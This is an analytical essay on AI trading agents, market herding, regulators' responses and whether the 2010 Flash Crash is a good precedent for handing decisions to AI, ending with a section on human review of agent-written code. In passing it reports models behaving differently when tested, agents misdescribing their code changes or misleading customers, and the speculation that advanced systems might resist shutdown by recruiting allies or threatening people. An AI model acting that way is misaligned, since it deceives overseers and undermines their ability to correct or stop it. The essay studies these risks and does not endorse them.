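Experiments on how well language models trade deserve more suspicion than those on herding. Researchers usually test an agent on past prices, and the model may already have read what happened next. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact values of important economic variables from the period their training covered. Asking such a model to predict the market in March 2020 therefore partly tests its memory. Many studies also used only a few well-known shares and a short period. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies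 Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li et al., 2025) tested published strategies on more shares over a longer period, and most of the reported advantage disappeared. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones.

These tests used models that are now at least a year old, and newer ones may trade better. But a better trader isn't necessarily safer for everybody else. An agent that always sold early whenever the market fell would limit its owner's losses, but its selling would make the fall worse.

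### Could a variety of models steady the market?

The effect of agents on a panic depends heavily on how much they agree. Suppose 100 of them each buy or sell $1 million of the same share, with either choice equally likely. Call the correlation between any two agents' choices *r*, so that 0 means they choose independently and 1 means they always make the same choice. The typical gap between buying and selling, measured by its standard deviation, is

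*$1 million × √(100 + 100 × 99 × r)*

| Correlation between agents | Typical gap between buying and selling |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $33 million |
| 0.5 | $71 million |
| 1 | $100 million |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the gap. But the same arithmetic supports the optimistic view, because people also panic together. If their correlation in a bad week is 0.5, replacing them with agents at 0.1 would cut the gap by more than half. Agents also don't get tired or frightened, and an agent whose owner has told it to look for bargains could buy at a point where the fast firms of 2010 had reached their limits.

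In a stock market that Lopez-Lira simulated in 2025, language models kept to the roles he gave them, such as value investor, trend follower or market maker. Firms could therefore make their agents trade differently from one another. But each firm chooses its agent's instructions for its own benefit, and it gains little from making its agent different for the market's sake.

Firms also buy from the same suppliers. In the Bank and FCA's survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for such systems. These figures suggest that a single fault could affect many firms at once. They don't measure herding, because two funds that use the same model with different instructions and data may still trade differently.

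The Flash Crash is another reason for doubt. The firms that stopped quoting shares that afternoon presumably used quite different programs, but similar limits on price moves made them stop together. An agent may well value a share at more than $30, but it can't buy at that price if its owner's risk limits forbid it. Varied models would help most if the people who set the limits varied those too.

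### What the officials have said

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the FPC, considered in *Monsters in the deep?* how AI models might harm financial stability (Hall, 2024). According to Global Trading's piece of the same title, his main worry was "deep trading agents" that their own traders might not fully understand. These agents could make markets more volatile or collude in ways that are hard to detect. He also warned that heads of trading would be held responsible for what the agents did.

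The Bank's assessment of the present danger has hardly changed since. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that Hall told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for now. In April 2026 the FPC thought that firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but said the risk could grow quickly. In November it still described the use of agents in systemically important functions as limited.

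The Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected this on the Bank's behalf and listed its surveys, roundtables, guidance and research. She agreed with the committee that stress tests specifically about AI were valuable, but offered to include AI in the Bank's wider scenario work instead. She promised that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified", but did not specify what level of AI use or kind of event would justify action.

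The Bank ran Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the BIS. The project used language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market to see which features of their design lead to herding. Breeden said such work could also explore whether agents' goals should include the public interest, and whether markets need something like a kill switch to stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

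In her June speech, she said that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed" and raised the kill switch as a question for research. CNA reported the speech as a signal that new rules were coming, which goes well beyond what she said. Officials can already halt the whole stock market, so a new switch would add most if it could stop AI agents and leave everyone else trading. That would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents. The switch would also remove any agents that were buying, which could leave a falling market with even fewer bids.

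Later statements were more cautious about regulation. In a speech published on 11 November, Hall spoke of a "new age of delegation" but, as Legal 500 summarises it, argued that the underlying problem was an old one, that anyone who acts for somebody else may pursue the wrong goal. He called for transparency and clear accountability under the existing rules rather than for new rules. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall also repeated his warnings about collusion and volatility, and said that agents could threaten the supply of liquidity.

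Five days later Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, listed herding, collusion and manipulation by self-learning programs among the dangers of AI, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But trading agents are one AI worry among several, and not yet the most pressing. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, mostly because of cyberattacks, complicated borrowing and the chance that AI companies' profits would disappoint. Borrowing was also prominent in the Bank of England's half-yearly report that month, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

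### Have the warnings led to limits?

Agents start out under more rules than Island's traders did in 1996. An agent that sets the terms of an order falls under the European and British rules on testing and kill switches, and American brokers must run the same automatic checks on its orders as on any others. Hall's argument for relying on existing rules is strongest here, because limits on the size and price of an order work the same way whether a person or a machine chose the trade.

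Testing is a weaker protection with AI agents than with fixed-rule programs. A program set to sell 9% of trading volume will follow the same rule next year, but an agent may change its behaviour when its supplier updates the model or when the news is unlike anything in the tests. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently when someone is testing them. Firms don't seem to have adjusted yet. In the October survey, controls on data before a system went live were more common than monitoring afterwards.

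Few authorities have gone beyond the older rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring but not trading. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology with investors, but withdrew it in 2025. The FCA told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly but can't impose them. The Bank of England and the FCA also run a consortium with industry experts, but the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) warn readers not to take the consortium's discussions as a sign of future policy.

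There are reasonable arguments for waiting. A limit written for the agents of 2026 might not suit those of 2028, and Canada's charge on messages showed that a rule aimed at fast traders can hurt small investors. But limits are easier to set before firms build their businesses around a technology, as the CFTC discovered when it tried to inspect trading firms' source code.

The NYSE's old Rule 95 left the choice of security and the total amount to the customer. As a modest limit, a regulator could apply the same rule to agents above a certain size, and relax it as evidence accumulated. This would slow decisions and perhaps reduce returns, and it would do nothing about people who approve whatever the agent suggests.

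The most concrete new measure came in October, when the FCA said its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. How much this helps depends largely on what counts as a near miss. Suppose a firm's agent misreads a company's accounts and tries to sell $500 million of its shares, but the broker's automatic check blocks the order. Prices don't move and nobody loses money, so other firms using the same model would learn about the fault only if that firm had to report it.

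## How good a precedent is this for delegating other decisions to AI?

Writers on AI risk often cite the Flash Crash as a warning about handing decisions to machines. The crash is good evidence that programs can together do damage that none of their owners intended. But these writers mostly leave out the forty years of automation before it, which are a closer match for gradual delegation to AI. It was also easier to delegate safely in the stock market than in most other areas.

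### The crash in writing about AI risk

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the crash a "historical precedent for gradual loss of control". By this Chin means small disruptions that build up and weaken a society until some event causes a catastrophe. Trading took years to automate and the market then fell in minutes, so a slow spread of AI could also end in a sudden disaster.

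The crash is a poor match for Chin's scenario, in which AI takes over people's jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. Chin acknowledges that the crash killed no one and did not reduce human autonomy. The link between gradual automation and a sudden fall is also weaker than it looks, because the market fell much further in October 1987, when people still did most of the trading.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a narrower claim in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the evidence supports better. They use the crash to illustrate feedback loops, in which each program's actions change the conditions that the others react to. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, which leaves little time to react when something goes wrong. They say that high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but did not cause it, which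 fits the trading records. Their suggested remedies include enforced pauses and staggered updates, so that AI systems don't all change at once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but one that lives on the profits of AI may not need to. Firms and states would gradually replace people with AI to keep up with rivals, even if none of them wanted the overall result. The paper's main text mentions trading programs only in passing and does not discuss the Flash Crash.

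In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect competition to push firms into handing decisions to AI. They think people would eventually lose the skills to take the decisions back, and switching the AI off would cost too much. They don't use trading as an example of this. They mention the Flash Crash in a passage about a possible "flash war", in which a small AI error sets off military retaliation before anyone can intervene.

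The longer history of trading would have supported their argument. The New York Stock Exchange automated because it feared losing orders to faster rivals, and within a few years it could not have reversed the change.

The same history fits poorly with Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They expect a system to drift away from what people want as it stops needing their work, yet trading got cheaper for investors as the floor traders left. One likely reason is that machines replaced only the middlemen. The customers were still people, or funds managing people's money, and trading firms had to compete for their orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose their wages and therefore their power as customers, a situation that never arose when the stock market was automated. The decline of the specialists' duty to buy in a falling market does support their argument.

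### Corrections to the usual story

Frazier (2024) writes in *Selling Spirals*, an article for the legal affairs site Lawfare, that the fall came on "an otherwise normal trading day" after a few algorithms "misread" the market, and that the $1 trillion loss was made up "thanks to human intervention". But the day was not otherwise normal, and the recovery was mostly not due to human intervention.

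Investors were already nervous by lunchtime. The SEC's slides from May 2010 show the euro falling further against the dollar and the yen after 1:00 p.m., and the NYSE switching to slower trading more often between 2:00 and 2:30, before the big sale of futures began. The program that carried out that sale followed its 9% rule without error. Many other investors wanted to sell too. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers' net sales of the E-mini were about 13 times as large as at the same time on the three previous days, according to FOW.

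According to the CFTC and SEC staff report, the E-mini steadied after an automatic five-second pause. That was too short for anyone to step in. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of the joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough if major news broke. People did matter in the trading of individual shares, where staff at trading firms decided when to resume. People also cancelled the worst trades that evening.

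Frazier gives a better example of people correcting a mistake by machines. In early 2024, a typing error in the results of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, made a forecast improvement in profitability look ten times larger than it was. Programs bought the shares, which rose 60% in after-hours trading and came back down once people noticed the error.

Because people did not rescue the market, this case gives more support to automatic stops that engineers design and test beforehand than to keeping someone on standby next to each AI system. People would still decide what happens after a stop.

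People also exaggerate the size and speed of the crash. Eisenpress (2024) writes in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, that algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars "in the blink of an eye". The E-mini's fall took about 13 minutes. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) quotes a Bloomberg figure of $862 billion over 20 minutes. Both amounts are changes in the value of all US shares, most of which nobody sold that afternoon. Sellers lost far less on the bad trades that exchanges let stand.

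### What carries over to AI

Trading passed to machines in small steps, most of which had some other purpose. A company could delegate to AI in the same way. It might let an agent draft replies to customers who want refunds, then approve refunds under £20, then under £200, and no single change would seem to need a debate. The steps could also come faster than they did in trading, which makes delegating to AI riskier. An exchange had to build a new system to automate each task, while a company can often give a general-purpose agent its next task by changing a few instructions.

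Businesses are likely to face about as much competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI as exchanges did to automate trading. Courts and tax offices should face less, because their users can't easily go elsewhere. They therefore have more freedom to keep people in charge, though they may still want to cut costs.

Speed is less of a problem in most other work. A loan application can wait an hour for a person to look at it, while a market maker's quote may be out of date within a millisecond. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents can create fast feedback loops in places that never had them, for example in a market such as household energy when many customers use agents to shop for them.

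Suppose three energy suppliers charge £100, £102 and £104 a month, and the agents acting for a million households all choose the cheapest. The first supplier cannot serve everyone, so it raises its price to £110. The agents all move to the second supplier, which also raises its price, so they move to the third. Most people wouldn't bother to switch to save £2, and that keeps such a market steady. The household energy market also has no equivalent of the five-second trading pause in Chicago.

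Public debate about AI agents has begun earlier in their adoption than it did for high-frequency trading, while many kinds of work still depend on them very little. That makes delegating to AI safer than delegating trading to algorithms was, but only if the debate leads to limits while they are still easy to impose.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Trading has several features that made mistakes easier to notice, stop or repair. Much of the work people might give to AI lacks them.

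| Trading programs | Other work for AI agents | AI compared with trading |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goals, such as selling a set number of shares | Often open-ended goals, such as increasing sales | Mostly riskier |
| Exchanges can cancel trades | Ranges from drafts to medical treatment | Safer for drafts, riskier for actions |
| Costs measurable within minutes | Quality may take years to show | Riskier |
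| Venues can stop trading | Work spread across many organisations | Riskier, unless the model's supplier can stop it |
| Exchanges record every order | Records vary widely | Riskier where records are poor |
| Programs do not resist being stopped | Advanced systems might | Riskier, by an unknown amount |

An open-ended goal gives an agent more ways to succeed that its owner would not accept. An agent told to increase sales might mislead customers, while a program with the 9% rule could go wrong only by selling futures too fast. Eisenpress goes further and argues that even a goal like this pushes an AI to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. On the other hand, a system more general than the 9% program might have noticed that the price was collapsing and asked whether to continue.

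An exchange can cancel a trade fairly easily, because both sides are known and it only has to reverse an entry in its records, but a hospital cannot undo a wrong dose. Mistakes are also harder to correct when feedback is slow. A fund can work out what a trade cost it on the same day, but a company may not discover a flaw in an AI-drafted contract until the contract ends up in court several years later.

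Most work for AI agents looks more like the currency market, where stopping one platform leaves dozens of others open, than like the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange. But many agents run on models from a few suppliers, and a supplier could switch off a faulty model for all its customers at once, though this would also interrupt the model's useful work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare future dependence on AI to dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without enormous disruption.

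Researchers still disagree about the crash, even though investigators had the full trading history of the E-mini. If one company's AI agent misleads another's and a third acts on the result, each company may have only part of the record.

The market is least useful as a guide to systems that might resist being stopped. Eisenpress asserts that a slightly more advanced AI could recruit human allies or threaten people to protect itself, but cites no test of this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest cutting some future systems off from outside networks because of this danger. No trading program in 2010 could have recruited allies or threatened anyone. Yet even a program that doesn't resist can be hard to stop, as Knight Capital found.

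### Software written by AI agents

Software is a good place to test the comparison, because AI agents already write a lot of it and programmers leave public records. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, anyone who wants to change a program can submit a "pull request". Other people or programs may review the proposed change before the project merges it into the program. A project can therefore delegate writing a change to an agent and still review the change itself.

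*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests that agents had submitted to popular projects. Its counts give the following breakdown.

| Who left a recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61% |
| Agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| At least one person | 5,350 | 16% |

People left a recorded review on only about one change in six. The share they checked is probably higher, because someone can read a change without leaving a comment.

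A figure's meaning can change as people repeat it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of *human* review. In the table, 61.4% is the share with no recorded review of any kind, while 84% had no human review. Both figures probably come from the same collection of agents' work. If so, citing 61.4% as the share without human review makes human checking look more common than the records show.

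The evidence so far suggests that people gradually give up checking, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found movement in the opposite direction. Among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects also seem to choose what to check. Those that skipped some reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. Stock exchanges never made a similar return to human work after automating it.

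The two studies can both be right because one counts changes and the other counts projects. Suppose one big project merges 900 changes without review, while nine small projects merge ten changes each and review them all. Then nine in ten projects review everything, yet 91% of the changes go unreviewed. The recovery in reviewing may also be partly due to agents checking agents. In the data behind the table, agents wrote 72% of all review comments.

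It may matter whether people or AI check the work. In a sample of 3,109 pull requests (proposed code changes), *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. This does not prove that AI reviewers are worse, since projects may leave them the changes nobody cares about. The study also measured how much of the AI reviewers' commentary on rejected or abandoned changes was useful, and for 12 of the 13 reviewers the average was below 60%.

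Delegating software development is safer than delegating trading in two respects. A change to code can usually wait until somebody has time to read it, and a project can restore an earlier version if the new one fails. But projects don't always take the time to review changes. In every month of the *3100 Opinions* data, the typical change by an agent was merged faster than the typical change by a person.

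Faults in software are harder to see than bad prices. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 22.7% of the problems that automatic scans found agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the program. Many of these may be trivial, but a serious fault can do harm that restoring the old code does not undo, such as exposing customers' data. Agents also sometimes misdescribe their changes, so a reviewer who reads only the summary may approve something quite different.

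Whether a company can return to having people check every decision depends on how many reviewers it keeps. Suppose AI agents submit 400 changes a week, and each takes a person half an hour to review. Checking all of them takes 200 hours, or five full-time engineers. Checking only 16% takes 32 hours, less than one engineer's week. If the company then lets the other four engineers go, it can't return to full checking without hiring and training replacements. It could calculate every year how many more reviewers full checking would require, as a regulator could have done for the trading floor.

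These studies cover public projects, many of which have volunteers and no product to sell. Companies writing private code may check less because they face more pressure to move fast, or check more because they have more to lose from a serious fault.

### What one famous case can prove

Chin picks one historical event to illustrate each of six risks. The Flash Crash represents gradual loss of control, the 2001 anthrax letters represent biological weapons, and the 1973 coup in Chile represents a sudden AI takeover. Chin does not assign probabilities to the risks, and examples chosen this way could not supply them, because a writer looking for a bad example would find one whether 5 or 50 of every 100 gradual handovers to machines ended badly.

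The Flash Crash is only one case, but it shows that programs can be unsafe together even if each follows its rules. To learn how often delegation goes wrong, a researcher would need a list of tasks handed to machines, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The list might include telephone exchanges, lifts, aircraft autopilots, railway signals and credit scoring. The researcher would also have to decide what counts as going wrong. Machine trading would be hard to classify, since its everyday savings have very probably exceeded its recorded losses so far.

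Famous cases could make delegation look either more or less dangerous than it is. Smooth handovers attract little attention, which makes failure seem more common. But slow failures can also go unnoticed. If a bank's lending program gradually began to reject customers who would have repaid, no single event would reveal the problem, and the bank would never see the repayments it had missed. The Flash Crash became a standard example partly because prices were public and exchanges kept detailed records. Where AI takes over work without public prices or detailed records, a comparable failure might never be documented well enough to cite.
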